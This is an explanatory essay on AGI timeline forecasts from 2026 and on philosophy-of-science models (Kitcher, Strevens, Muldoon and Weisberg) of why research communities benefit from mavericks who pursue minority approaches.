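# Division of cognitive labour and the value of mavericks in forecasting AGI

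## What is a maverick in AGI forecasting?

The division of cognitive labour is how a research community distributes its members among different theories, methods and questions. Philosophers of science have modelled it since 1990, and several have argued that a community does better when some members work on ideas that most of their colleagues reject. Two of them, Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon, used "maverick" for simulated scientists who avoid approaches that others have already explored. More broadly, a maverick is anyone who works on, or forecasts from, an approach that most of the community has rejected or never tried.

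The argument might apply to the field of AI safety, whose members try to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm. Much of their planning depends on the arrival date of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled people at nearly all cognitive work. Nobody knows that date, and in 2026 opinion in the field moved sharply towards an early one. In November METR, which measures what AI systems can do, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, gave that estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* as the main reason for moving their forecasts earlier. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, defended a forecast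 of superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans) by 2030, after a year and a half of arguing that models lacked basic learning abilities. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, collected similar reactions and thought they went in the right direction, though he worried that some people were overreacting.

Forecasters should update on good evidence, but a field may lose something when everyone updates together on the same evidence. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) describes writing an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, then growing uneasy with the conclusion. METR had studied how much AI was speeding up AI research at one company, but not whether automated AI research leads to superintelligence, the step that people with long timelines usually dispute. If nobody in the field still doubted that step, researchers would have little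 reason to examine it.

### What the forecasts are about

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach AGI or some comparable threshold, and is best expressed as a probability distribution over years. The choice of threshold matters a lot. Mowshowitz lists several that people have in mind, including the first AI system with some particular capability, the moment AI takes over AI research, and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome.

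In *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside, which looks distinct from the valley but has no clear edge when hikers reach it. He thinks AI is already in this unclear region, so he forecasts "transformative AI" instead. He defines this loosely as AI that could take over the world if its aims went wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

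Other forecasters use different thresholds for AGI. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) polls AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a wave of the survey for which the organisers defined AGI as a system on sale to the public that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) asked Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, how likely it is that an "intelligence explosion", a runaway acceleration of AI progress, will produce AI more competent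 than any human expert before 2029.

| Forecaster and date | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 (Lifland and colleagues) | Superhuman AI researcher: a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human team without AI | Likely during 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
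| Kokotajlo, November 2026 (Patel) | Intelligence explosion before 2029 | Above 50% |
| Erdil, November 2026 (Patel) | Intelligence explosion before 2029 | About 20% |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Ord, 2026 (Forethought) | Transformative AI | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years |
| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
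| LEAP superforecasters, April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |

The LEAP figures need the most care. The forecast date may fall some years after a system can first do the work, because the system must also become cheap enough and most of the panel must agree about it. But 2050 is the median only for futures in which the panel agrees before 2100. Combined with the 80% chance of such agreement, it implies roughly a 40% chance by 2050, so the experts' unconditional median is later than 2050. The experts also answered about six months before METR published its estimate.

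In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in April that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers, had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and by November he and his whole team thought 2027 likely. The team reads METR's report as showing that AI has made overall progress 1.7 times as fast as before. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. This is a big revision to base mainly on one report about one company. The team admits that its rushed modelling may contain errors, but doubts that any would change the main conclusion.

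Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about how likely a "software-only singularity" is. In this scenario, the stock of computing power and, roughly, the supply of real-world data stay fixed, but better AI systems use them more efficiently to do AI research, which yields still better systems. If this loop ran for long enough before stopping, it might deliver something like ten years of progress in six months. Erdil told Patel that the evidence supports a 10–20% chance of this over the next three years. Kokotajlo thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not to come in 2027, and that a large acceleration will probably follow. Both agreed that the gap between their probabilities is not huge.

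It used to be wider. In an earlier interview with Patel, Erdil and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu expected AGI to take another three decades. According to the episode description in Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, they rejected an intelligence explosion as implausible.

Some of the best-known doubters offer no date for AGI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that people and organisations adapt slowly and that this will set the pace of social change. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years, so the useful question is how to make testing faster. Their argument builds on Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, which likened AI to electricity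 and the internet and contrasted this view with that of AI as a superintelligent entity.

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, counts Narayanan among the "responsible AI sceptics". These sceptics accept that AI is progressing fast and that machines could in principle do whatever human minds do. They doubt only the speed and scale that others predict. Williams leans this way too, but concedes that none of the sceptical arguments he knows is decisive. He also thinks that the strongest of them do not undermine the claim about where AI is heading.

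### Early or late, fast or slow

Takeoff speed is how fast AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. A fast takeoff takes months or less, and a slow one takes years or decades. Takeoff speed is a separate question from when AGI will arrive, since someone can expect AGI soon and still expect a slow takeoff.

Kokotajlo combines an early date with a fast takeoff. Paul Christiano, head of the Alignment Research Center, does the same with less confidence. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports Christiano's estimate that, if nobody slows down, there is a one-in-three chance that superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government will exist within a year.

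Ord and Erdil both forecast a later date for AGI and a slower takeoff. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* presents Ord's argument that coding may not be what limits AI research. Researchers also have to decide which experiments to run, notice the conceptual problems that matter and invent new architectures, and AI has yet to show those abilities. Even if it acquired them, progress might level off. Economic growth could still be very fast in a slow takeoff. In that earlier interview, Erdil and Besiroglu rejected an intelligence explosion but still expected an economy that doubles every year or two.

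Scott Alexander, who helped write AI 2027, is the most likely example of a forecaster who combines an early date with a slow takeoff. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he defines a "superhuman gap" as the time between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI being obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. He gives a 25% chance that the gap lasts less than a year, 50% that it lasts less than four years and 75% that it lasts less than ten. He therefore considers a takeoff longer than a year three times as likely as a shorter one. These estimates don't give a calendar date, so counting him as an early forecaster relies partly on his association with AI 2027.

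The view that AGI will arrive late but take off fast is coherent, although it has no obvious defender in late 2026. Eliezer Yudkowsky developed an older picture in which a single program keeps rewriting its own code and reaches superintelligence before anyone can step in. That picture doesn't depend on a particular date, so someone who thought the necessary insight was forty years off could hold it today.

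In practice the two questions are hard to separate, because a feedback loop in AI research would both bring superintelligence forward and shorten the takeoff. Erdil's doubt about the loop therefore applies to both the date and the speed, and the question on Patel's podcast, about an explosion before 2029, combines the two in one number. Kapoor and colleagues add another quantity, how fast AI changes the world once it exists. Alexander expects superhuman AI to arrive before human-level AI has finished spreading through the economy, so a fast takeoff can happen alongside a slow spread.

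### A minority of which group?

Erdil's forecast makes him unusual among people who work on AI safety. Williams describes many of them, along with many in the neighbouring rationalist and effective altruist communities, as having converged on a single outlook, in which AI will soon automate most of the work of improving AI, superintelligence will quickly follow, and the world will change radically very shortly afterwards. On the LEAP panel, Kokotajlo would be the outlier, though Erdil would still look rather bold. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, ten years before the experts' median of 2050, even though full automation sounds like a harder threshold than the one the experts were forecasting.

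Views differ again further from the technology industry. A commenter on a forum copy of an essay by Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, described someone asking a room of computational physicists whether AI could soon replace them. They laughed, and one replied, "not in our lifetimes." This is a single anecdote from early 2025, but it suggests that only a small group of people may consider 2040 a late forecast for AGI.

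The labels are relative even among specialists. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, Erdil and Matthew Barnett worked out that Erdil's timeline to AGI was about three times as long as Barnett's, which was in turn about three times as long as that of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Barnett therefore had a short timeline compared with Erdil but a long one compared with Amodei. Some years earlier, Barnett had written in *Updating my AI timelines* that people had come to see him as "a long AI timelines guy". He had not intended this, and by then he no longer thought AGI was that far off.

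The meaning of "long" has also changed. Toner recalled in April 2025 that, before ChatGPT, people with "short" timelines argued that there was a real chance of extremely advanced AI within their lifetimes, perhaps within 10 or 20 years. Their opponents saw no evidence that it would come in the next 30. By that usage, Erdil's forecast of 2040, fourteen years away, is a short timeline. A workable definition today is that a long timeline puts AGI more than about ten years away, which includes Erdil, the LEAP medians and Ord's 2038. Ord would decline the label. He urges people to hold "broad" timelines, and he gives about a one in five chance of transformative AI within five years.

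### Forecasts, methods and work

The mavericks discussed so far have been people with unusual forecasts. A person can also be a maverick by using an unusual forecasting method or by doing unusual work, and having one of these traits does not guarantee having the others.

Tadepalli disputes the forecast using much the same tools as the people he disagrees with, but with different inputs. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff had reported that AI let them work up to 12 times as fast. Tadepalli put a more modest sevenfold speed-up into a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt and got the startling result that Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of headcount to keep using frontier AI instead of an older model. On the same assumptions, that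 implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times, and an overall acceleration from AI of 10–12%. Tadepalli thinks the true figure is somewhat higher. He suspects that much of Anthropic's remaining acceleration comes from extra computing power for experiments, which a company would naturally buy once its researchers became more productive.

The opposite case is a new method that barely changes the forecast. The AI Futures Project's model originally relied on METR's "time horizon", the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take skilled people. But nobody knew what length would amount to full automation of coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways of setting that threshold, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on revenue. Their forecast became only slightly earlier. In November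 the team ran a few simple extrapolations alongside its main model, and nearly all of them predicted a superhuman AI researcher between early 2027 and mid-2028. Several of these methods draw on figures from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

A difference of method can also stay hidden for years. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that two people may expect the same scores on AI benchmarks and still disagree widely about AGI, because one of them thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to it. It gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027, and Erdil. A survey that asked them only about next year's scores might not reveal their disagreement.

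Finally, people can do unusual work without forecasting an unusual date for AGI. Kapoor and colleagues expect rapid gains in capability, as most people in AI safety do, but they have founded an organisation to study what slows AI's effects on society and how society could become more resilient. They also give AI agents long, messy research tasks whose answers are hard to check. In the first results, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. They say that few others take both AI's potential and its bottlenecks seriously. Erdil, by contrast, held some of the longest timelines in the debate when he co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work. He later joined Google DeepMind. His forecast set him apart from the AI safety field, but many people with much shorter timelines would gladly have taken the same jobs.

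Philosophers of science distinguish between believing a theory, which means thinking it true, and pursuing it, which means working on it. A person can pursue a theory without believing it. If every safety researcher adopted the AI Futures Project's forecast, the field would lose its unusual forecasts but could keep some of its unusual work. A researcher who expected AGI in 2028 might still spend the next three years on a project that could not produce useful results until 2035.

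## Why would a community want people working on a theory it thinks is probably wrong?

*The Division of Cognitive Labor*, by the philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990), approaches this question through the history of chemistry. In 1774 nearly every chemist in Europe accepted the phlogiston theory, which explained burning as the release of a fire-like substance from the burning material. By 1804 Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry had replaced it. Kitcher imagines that the balance of evidence shifted at one exact moment. Just before noon on April 23, 1787, the phlogiston theory has a probability of 0.51 and the new chemistry 0.49. At noon Lavoisier performs an important experiment that reverses the two probabilities. If all chemists follow the evidence, they all accept the phlogiston theory that morning and switch to Lavoisier's chemistry soon after the news reaches them.

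Every chemist in the story has made a reasonable choice, but the result is bad for chemistry. Before the experiment, nobody except presumably Lavoisier was developing the theory that now leads, and after it nobody develops the other theory, which still has a 49% chance of being true. Kitcher imagines a "philosopher-monarch" who can assign scientists to theories and wants the community to reach the truth eventually. This ruler would prefer some chemists to be a little slow to see which theory was ahead. The community optimum is the distribution of researchers that gives the community its best chance of reaching its goal. Kitcher claims that rational individuals who each choose the best-supported option can miss it.

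The LessWrong post *research motivations and the division of cognitive labor* objects that rational scientists would suspend judgement between two theories with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, since any new result could change which is more probable. That seems right about belief, but a chemist who has suspended judgement still has to decide which experiments to run. Kitcher also thinks the problem can arise when one theory is much better supported than the other.

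Kitcher gives two real examples. Joseph Priestley and a handful of others were still trying to revive the phlogiston theory in the 1790s. Kitcher agrees with the historian Thomas Kuhn that Priestley probably held out longer than was reasonable, but he thinks it was no bad thing for chemistry that the theory got every chance. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have proved that Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift required impossibly large forces. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory anyway, and in the 1960s the field came to accept that continents move.

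Kitcher approves of the role that both Priestley and du Toit played, though Priestley was wrong and du Toit was broadly right. He therefore has to show that supporting such mavericks was a good bet at the time, whether or not they turned out to be right.

### Believing a theory and working on it

One reply is that scientists can pursue a theory without believing it, a distinction Kitcher credits to the philosopher Larry Laudan. Every chemist could accept the 51/49 odds while some kept working on the phlogiston theory. Kitcher accepts the distinction but doubts that it removes the puzzle.

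A scientist who wants only to have true beliefs will accept the better-supported theory because it is more likely to be true. For the same reason, she should work on it, since developing a theory that is probably false will probably lead her to more falsehoods. She has a reason to believe one theory and work on another only when she considers her colleagues. If forty of them are already developing the better-supported theory, the community may gain more if she works on the other one.

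Kitcher's argument depends on individual scientists having a rather narrow aim. Lichtenstein's *(Mis)Understanding scientific disagreement* uses cases from 16th-century astronomy and 20th-century geology and biology to argue that scientists who choose rival research programmes often disagree more about which theory will do best in future, or which addresses the most significant data, than about which is currently the most successful. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, treat deciding whether to pursue an idea as weighing costs against benefits. A chemist might then have her own good reasons to work on the less probable theory, such as that it was cheap to test.

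These reasons make variety more likely, but they don't ensure that the right number of people work on each theory. If all chemists weigh the pros and cons in the same way, they will all pick the same project again. Somebody has to consider how many people are already working on it.

### Fifty chemists and two methods

Kitcher shows how numbers matter with an example about methods rather than theories, because the algebra is easier. A community of chemists wants to find the structure of a very important molecule, and they can either use X-ray crystallography or guess and build toy models. Everybody agrees that an individual has a better chance with X-rays, so everybody uses X-rays, and Kitcher writes that "they are still working on the problem." The example plainly alludes to the discovery of the structure of DNA, although the real methods were less separate. James Watson and Francis Crick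 built models, but they relied on X-ray measurements by Rosalind Franklin and her colleagues.

Each method has a return function, which gives the chance that the method succeeds when a certain number of people work on it. The chance is zero when nobody does, rises as people join, and levels off at a ceiling that Kitcher calls the method's intrinsic prospects. If the community has N members and n of them use X-rays, its chance of finding the structure is

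p₁(n) + p₂(N − n)

minus the chance that both methods succeed. Kitcher sets that last chance to zero to simplify the algebra, so at most one of the methods can work.

His simpler return function is p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the ceiling and k measures how quickly the method responds to extra people. Returns diminish from the start, so the first person contributes most and each later one contributes less. The community does best when moving one more person in either direction would no longer help, which happens at

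n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

Kitcher gives no numbers, so suppose there are 50 chemists, X-rays have a ceiling of 0.6, models have a ceiling of 0.3, and k is 0.2 for both. The formula gives 26.7, so 27 chemists should use X-rays and 23 should build models. The community's probability of success is then about 0.89, compared with 0.60 if everyone uses X-rays.

| People on X-rays / models | Chance of success if at most one method can work | Chance of success if the methods succeed or fail independently |
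|---|---|---|
| 50 / 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 45 / 5 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| 34 / 16 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| 27 / 23 | 0.89 | 0.72 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few people to leave the first method. In the middle column, five model-builders out of fifty chemists provide nearly two-thirds of the possible gain, and beyond about fifteen the number hardly matters. The chemists therefore don't need to find the exact optimum, as long as some of them work on the second method.

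The right-hand column shows how much Kitcher's simplification adds to the gain from dividing the labour. Without it, the gain falls from 29 percentage points to 12, although the conclusions remain qualitatively similar, as he says. When both methods can work, some of the model-builders' successes only duplicate an answer that the crystallographers would have found anyway. If models worked only in cases where X-rays also worked, a second team could still speed things up, but it wouldn't raise the chance of eventually getting an answer. A maverick is most useful when the maverick's approach and the majority's are unlikely to both succeed.

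Nobody should leave the better method when kN is smaller than ln p₁ − ln p₂, which in the example is ln 2, or about 0.69. The first model-builder adds roughly 0.3k to the community's chance of success. The last crystallographer adds roughly 0.6k × e^(−kN), which is smaller only if e^(−kN) is below one half. So the crystallographers should all stay until they have reached half of their method's maximum chance of success. With k at 0.2, a community of three should all use X-rays. A community of fifty should do the same if k is below about 0.014, in which case all fifty together would have less than a 30% chance of success.

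### Chemists who want the prize

Kitcher asks how the chemists could reach a good split without anyone assigning them to teams. Telling them what everyone else is doing won't help if each only wants to be on the successful team. At the optimal split, with 27 chemists on X-rays and 23 building models, a model-builder knows that the X-ray team has about a 60% chance of success and her own team about 30%, so she and the other 22 model-builders will move to X-rays.

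Kitcher then imagines a neighbouring country whose chemists are "ruthless egoists". Each wants to win a prize for discovering the structure, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. A chemist's chance of the prize is therefore the chance that the method works divided by the number of people using it. When all fifty use X-rays, each has a 1.2% chance. The first to switch to models has a 5.4% chance, so somebody switches, and others follow until the advantage disappears, at 34 crystallographers and 16 model-builders. The community's chance of success is then 0.887, less than one percentage point below the optimum of 0.894, even though seven chemists are using the wrong method for the best division of labour.

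Kitcher concludes that greed and ambition, which people usually regard as threats to science, can sometimes make a scientific community do better than one whose members seek only the truth. He also suggests that stubbornness, personal loyalty and political commitment might keep some people working on an unpopular method.

In *Societies of Minds*, Thagard (1993) explains how scientists could end up working on different theories without unusual motives. Information spreads through science slowly and incompletely. Papers take months or years to appear, some scientists hold back their results, and nobody can read everything. Two scientists who reason the same way may therefore have different evidence and choose different projects. In Kitcher's phlogiston example, slow post would have delayed the mass move away from phlogiston even if no chemist was irrational or vain.

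### Why one defector may achieve nothing

The egoists divide themselves so neatly because a single model-builder is already quite useful. Kitcher thought this might be unrealistic. Some methods need a critical mass of people before they yield much, so he also considered an S-shaped return function, which rises slowly, then steeply, then slowly again. For this version he uses k to mean the share of the community that a method needs in order to reach its ceiling. Up to that point the chance of success is

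p(3n² − 2n³/kN) / k²N²

and beyond it the chance stays at p.

Suppose that each method needs 15 of the 50 chemists, so k is 0.3, and that the ceilings are still 0.6 and 0.3. Any split with at least 15 people on each method gives the community a 0.9 chance of success. Dividing is always best when k is below one half, because there are enough people for both methods to reach their ceilings. It can still be best when k is between one half and 1, even though neither method may reach its ceiling. Once k reaches 1, a single method can use the whole community, and everyone should work on the better one.

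If all 50 work on X-rays, 35 of them add nothing, since 15 would have been enough. But no egoist has a reason to leave, because a lone model-builder would have about a 0.4% chance of the prize, compared with 1.2% for staying. She wouldn't help the community much either, because one person realises barely 1% of the second method's potential. With the earlier return function, she would have realised 18%.

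A laboratory can escape this trap if its director can move everybody at once. If four people switch together, each has about a 1.3% chance of the prize, slightly better than before. A fifth person who joins them has a 1.6% chance, so others have a reason to follow, and people keep switching until both methods are fully staffed. Kitcher concludes that "a certain amount of local autocracy" in laboratories can make a scientific community more flexible. The example also suggests that a lone dissenter may be worth very little to a field, while a small group may be worth a lot if it is large enough to make progress and attract others.

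Kitcher assumes that scientists can change methods without any time or effort. Viola (2015) objects in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* that a chemist who has always used X-rays must refit her laboratory and read the literature before she can do anything useful with models, and that other switches would take months of training. He concludes that a community that wants variety should create it through training and hiring, for example by having different doctoral programmes teach different methods. Hiring can also make a lack of variety permanent, since a department full of people committed to one approach is unlikely to appoint somebody from the other.

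### Credit for being first

Michael Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, used Kitcher's idea that rewards could divide the labour to explain science's priority rule. Under this rule, the first person to make a discovery gets the credit, and everyone else working towards it gets little or nothing, however close they came. Rubin and Schneider (2021), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, quote his definition of the rule, under which scientists receive rewards only for what they achieve, whatever their effort or talent, and only the first discovery of a fact or procedure counts as an achievement.

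Strevens argues that the priority rule, which credits only the first discovery, reflects what society gets out of research, since finding the same thing a second time adds little. His argument covers a case that Kitcher's simplification leaves out. Kitcher assumes that at most one method can work, so crystallographers and model-builders can never beat each other to the answer. When both methods can work, the team with the weaker method will more often find the structure second. The priority rule therefore makes the weaker method less attractive and draws more people to the stronger one.

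Muldoon and Weisberg (2011) report in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor* that Strevens compared the priority rule with a scheme that rewards scientists according to how much each adds to a project's chance of success. Under both schemes, some scientists work on the less promising project, but the priority rule puts more scientists on the more promising one, which is closer to the optimum in his model. Strevens therefore defends having some people on the unlikely project, but fewer than the alternative scheme would put there.

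The rule works this way only if scientists expect to get credit for being first. Rubin and Schneider point out that they often don't get it. The economist Thomas Schelling is famous for a simple model of how neighbourhoods become segregated, but James Sakoda had devised a more general version about twenty years earlier. Other researchers heard of Schelling's model first and credited him, without anyone cheating.

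Rubin and Schneider simulated a community of 100 scientists in which news of a discovery spreads from person to person, so well-connected scientists tend to get the credit when two people discover the same thing. The scientists start at the best possible division, with 70 on the stronger programme and 30 on the weaker one. Newcomers then choose a programme partly by how often people from their own social group have recently won credit there, and the community drifts away from the best division quite quickly. It isn't clear that this drift lowers the chance of success much. With the return functions they chose, the 70/30 division succeeds about 92% of the time, and putting all 100 scientists on the stronger programme would succeed about 91% of the time. A drift towards the weaker programme would lower the chance of success more.

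Scientists also don't choose their projects entirely for themselves. Viola repeats a complaint by the philosopher Alvin Goldman that Kitcher overlooks funding agencies, which can support a second method directly. They can also favour one method over others. In July 2014 neuroscientists published an open letter about the European Commission's funding of the Human Brain Project, which aimed to simulate a brain on computers, starting from single neurons. The almost 800 European scientists who signed the letter feared that the project would squeeze out research that starts from high-level brain functions. Viola compares this to the choice between toy models and X-rays, except that one powerful funder strongly influenced the choice.

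### When a theory has lost too much support

Kitcher returns to his original problem, the choice between two rival theories. Everyone agrees on the theories' probabilities, q₁ for the leader and q₂ for the rival, which add to 1. Both theories face anomalies, problems that a theory must solve before it can win general acceptance. The community can put everybody on the leading theory or divide its members between the two, and Kitcher compares the results at a later "time of reckoning".

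If everybody has worked on the leading theory and it is true, the community gains an amount u₁. If it is false, the community loses the same amount. Concentrating is therefore worth q₁u₁ − q₂u₁ on average. A divided community gains a smaller amount, u₂, if the true theory overcomes its anomalies while the false one fails to do so despite a fair trial. If neither theory wins in this way, it gains nothing. Let p be the chance that a true theory overcomes its anomalies once it has enough people working on it. One of the two theories is true and both have enough people, so dividing is worth pu₂ on average, whatever the odds between them. The community should divide when

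p·u₂ > (q₁ − q₂)·u₁

If p is 0.8 and u₂ is three-quarters of u₁, the left side is 0.6u₁. At odds of 70/30 the right side is 0.4u₁, and the community should divide. At 90/10 it is 0.8u₁, and everyone should work on the leading theory. The recommendation changes at 80/20, where the two sides are equal.

So a minority view can deserve a full research team while most people think it is wrong, but in this example it no longer does once growing evidence against it pushes its probability below 20%. That makes Priestley harder to defend than Kitcher suggests. By the late 1790s the phlogiston theory's chances were probably well below 20%, and a handful of holdouts may also have been too few to test it properly. The best defence of Priestley is that the community lost almost nothing by having one chemist work on the theory, a consideration this model leaves out.

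If researchers leave a theory but its probability, given the evidence, is still 30%, the community has as much reason as before to want people working on it, and those who remain become harder to replace. Staying becomes pointless only when too few are left to make progress, and even then the community would do better to add researchers than to give up.

The threshold also depends on how bad it is for everybody to back the wrong theory. Kitcher sets this loss equal to the gain from backing the right one. If a mistake only wasted time and counted as zero, the community in the example should stop dividing its labour once the leading theory's probability reached 60%. If the loss were twice the gain, it should keep dividing until that probability reached about 87%. People who agree about the evidence can disagree about whether a minority still deserves support if they differ over how bad a mistake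 would be.

Ambition can help here too, though less precisely. Kitcher supposes that scientists want to be remembered as early champions of the winning theory. They then tend to divide in proportion to the odds, so at 70/30 about 35 of 50 would work on the leading theory and 15 on the rival. But at 90/10 the same motive could leave about five people on the rival, if so few could still develop it properly, even though the inequality implies that nobody should work on it.

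### What the scientists would have to know

All of these models require the community to recognise the right answer when somebody finds it. That is plausible for the structure of a molecule but much less so for a theory, so Kitcher assumes that any theory that overcomes all its anomalies is correct, which he calls "very optimistic". He admits in a footnote that ingenious people can keep a false theory looking plausible. A committed minority would then do some harm as well as good, because it would be skilled at prolonging arguments that ought to end.

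Rewards for being first are also less useful when the first answer may be wrong. In *Novelty versus Replicability*, Romero (2017) argues that Strevens's case for the priority rule relies on the unstated assumption that findings will replicate, meaning that other scientists who repeat the work will get the same result. He questions that assumption with evidence from studies of science itself. If many published findings don't hold up, the rule may reward people for producing errors quickly.

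Strevens later examined how the rule could fail in *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013). According to the abstract, the rule should, if all goes well, steer scientists towards promising new ideas and away from fashionable ones that already have too many people. Yet real scientists often crowd into mainstream projects. In Viola's summary of Strevens's explanation, there may be no objective measure for years of whether a project is succeeding, so other scientists have to judge it. They may underrate an unpopular project and cut off its funding before it can produce an indisputable result. The prize for being right then does little to attract mavericks, because they don't expect to last long enough to win it.

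Muldoon and Weisberg concentrated on two other assumptions that Kitcher and Strevens make, that scientists know how many people are working on each project and that they know how each project's chance of success depends on that number. They accept that scientists in a very small field, such as the one that discovered the structure of DNA, may know what all their colleagues are doing. But they doubt that this is true of most fields today, so they built computer simulations in which scientists know less.

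In the first set of simulations, 500 scientists chose between an easier project and a harder one that needed more people to reach the same maximum chance of success. Each was rewarded according to how much they added to their project's chances. Muldoon and Weisberg scattered the scientists over a square of 35 by 35 units whose opposite edges join up, with distance representing how hard it is to communicate. When all the scientists could see what everyone else was doing, they divided much as in Strevens's model, with most on the harder project. When they could see no further than 12 units, about half the maximum distance, most chose the easier project. Below 7 units, nobody chose the harder one. Scientists who could see only a few colleagues did not realise that the easier project already had enough people.

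These simulated scientists were rewarded for their individual contributions, which differs slightly from the lottery Kitcher described, but his egoists would make the same mistake. In the earlier example, with ceilings of 0.6 and 0.3 and diminishing returns, all fifty chemists might start out on X-rays. A chemist who knows about nine of her colleagues there will see that the method is crowded and switch to models. If she knows about only eight, she will think she has a better chance of the prize by staying. If nobody knows about more than eight others, all fifty will stay.

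This result is in tension with Thagard's suggestion that poor communication helps to divide the labour, although the two concern different kinds of ignorance. Scientists may choose different projects when they have seen different evidence, as Thagard expected, but they may all choose the same one if they agree about the projects and don't know where everyone else is working.

In their second set of simulations, Muldoon and Weisberg let the scientists see which project everyone else had chosen, but gave them different beliefs about how easy each project was. These beliefs were right on average, but too many scientists still chose the easier project. About 1% were on the wrong project when beliefs varied a little, and 7% when the typical error was as large as the harder project's true value. The figure rose to nearly 12% when one project was much easier than the other. With only 50 scientists,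 about 17% wrongly chose the harder project instead, even when beliefs varied little.

These percentages count misplaced scientists, and misplacing many of them may barely reduce the chance of success. In the worked example above, the egoists had 14% of the chemists in the wrong place, but this lowered the chance of success by less than one percentage point. Disagreement about the odds therefore looks like a modest problem, at least when a method doesn't need a critical mass of scientists. Ignorance about where colleagues are working is more serious, because it can leave a project with nobody working on it. The two kinds of error can even offset each other. When Muldoon and Weisberg combined them, scientists who could see between 5 and 9 units did better than those who could see somewhat further, because some of them mistakenly thought the harder project was easy and went to work on it.

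Muldoon and Weisberg also question what the probabilities mean. Phlogiston chemists never had any chance of discovering how chemical reactions work, and the biologists who believed that DNA carries heredity were right all along. If a project's true chance of success is either zero or one, then a figure like 0.3 can only describe what scientists believe, and they have little reason to agree on it, especially when an approach is new. This weakens the claim that self-interested scientists will divide themselves well, since each may be acting on a different estimate. It weakens the case for hedging less, because a community that doesn't know which theory is true still has to decide how to divide its people, and it can do that using its own beliefs about the odds.

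Kitcher anticipated part of the criticism, replying that precise probabilities are an idealisation and that in practice scientists have an ordinary sense of whether too many or too few people are working on something. In his simpler model a rough sense is often enough, because a wide range of divisions of labour work almost equally well. But the simulations suggest that scientists in a large field may lack even a rough sense of this.

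Muldoon and Weisberg agreed with Kitcher that communities are often right to hedge, but they rejected the explanation of how scientists manage this, and doubted that adding more realistic assumptions to the same models would fix it. They proposed starting again with simulated scientists who know very little at first and decide what to work on as they learn from their own and others' successes and failures.

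## Do mavericks help in simulated research communities?

Muldoon and Weisberg had already built a model of the kind they called for. In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2009), they reported that mavericks were far better than other scientists at finding important results, and that a few mavericks made the rest of the community more productive. Six years later, three other philosophers read the program and found that errors in it had produced much of this advantage. Several people have since rebuilt the model, and in some of the new versions communities that mix mavericks with other scientists do better, but for different reasons and only under certain conditions.

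### A map of possible research

Kitcher's chemists all want the same answer, and the competition ends when one of them finds it. Weisberg and Muldoon think most research is different. They give the example of synthetic biology, where each group's discoveries gave the others more to do. One group of chemists made new building blocks for DNA, another put them into a strand, and a third used computers to study how stable the resulting molecules were.

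They represent such a field as an epistemic landscape, a map on which each point is a research approach and the height of the point is the importance of what that approach would reveal. An approach combines a question, instruments, a method of analysis and background theory. Similar approaches lie close together. The whole map covers a narrow topic, about the scope of a specialised conference.

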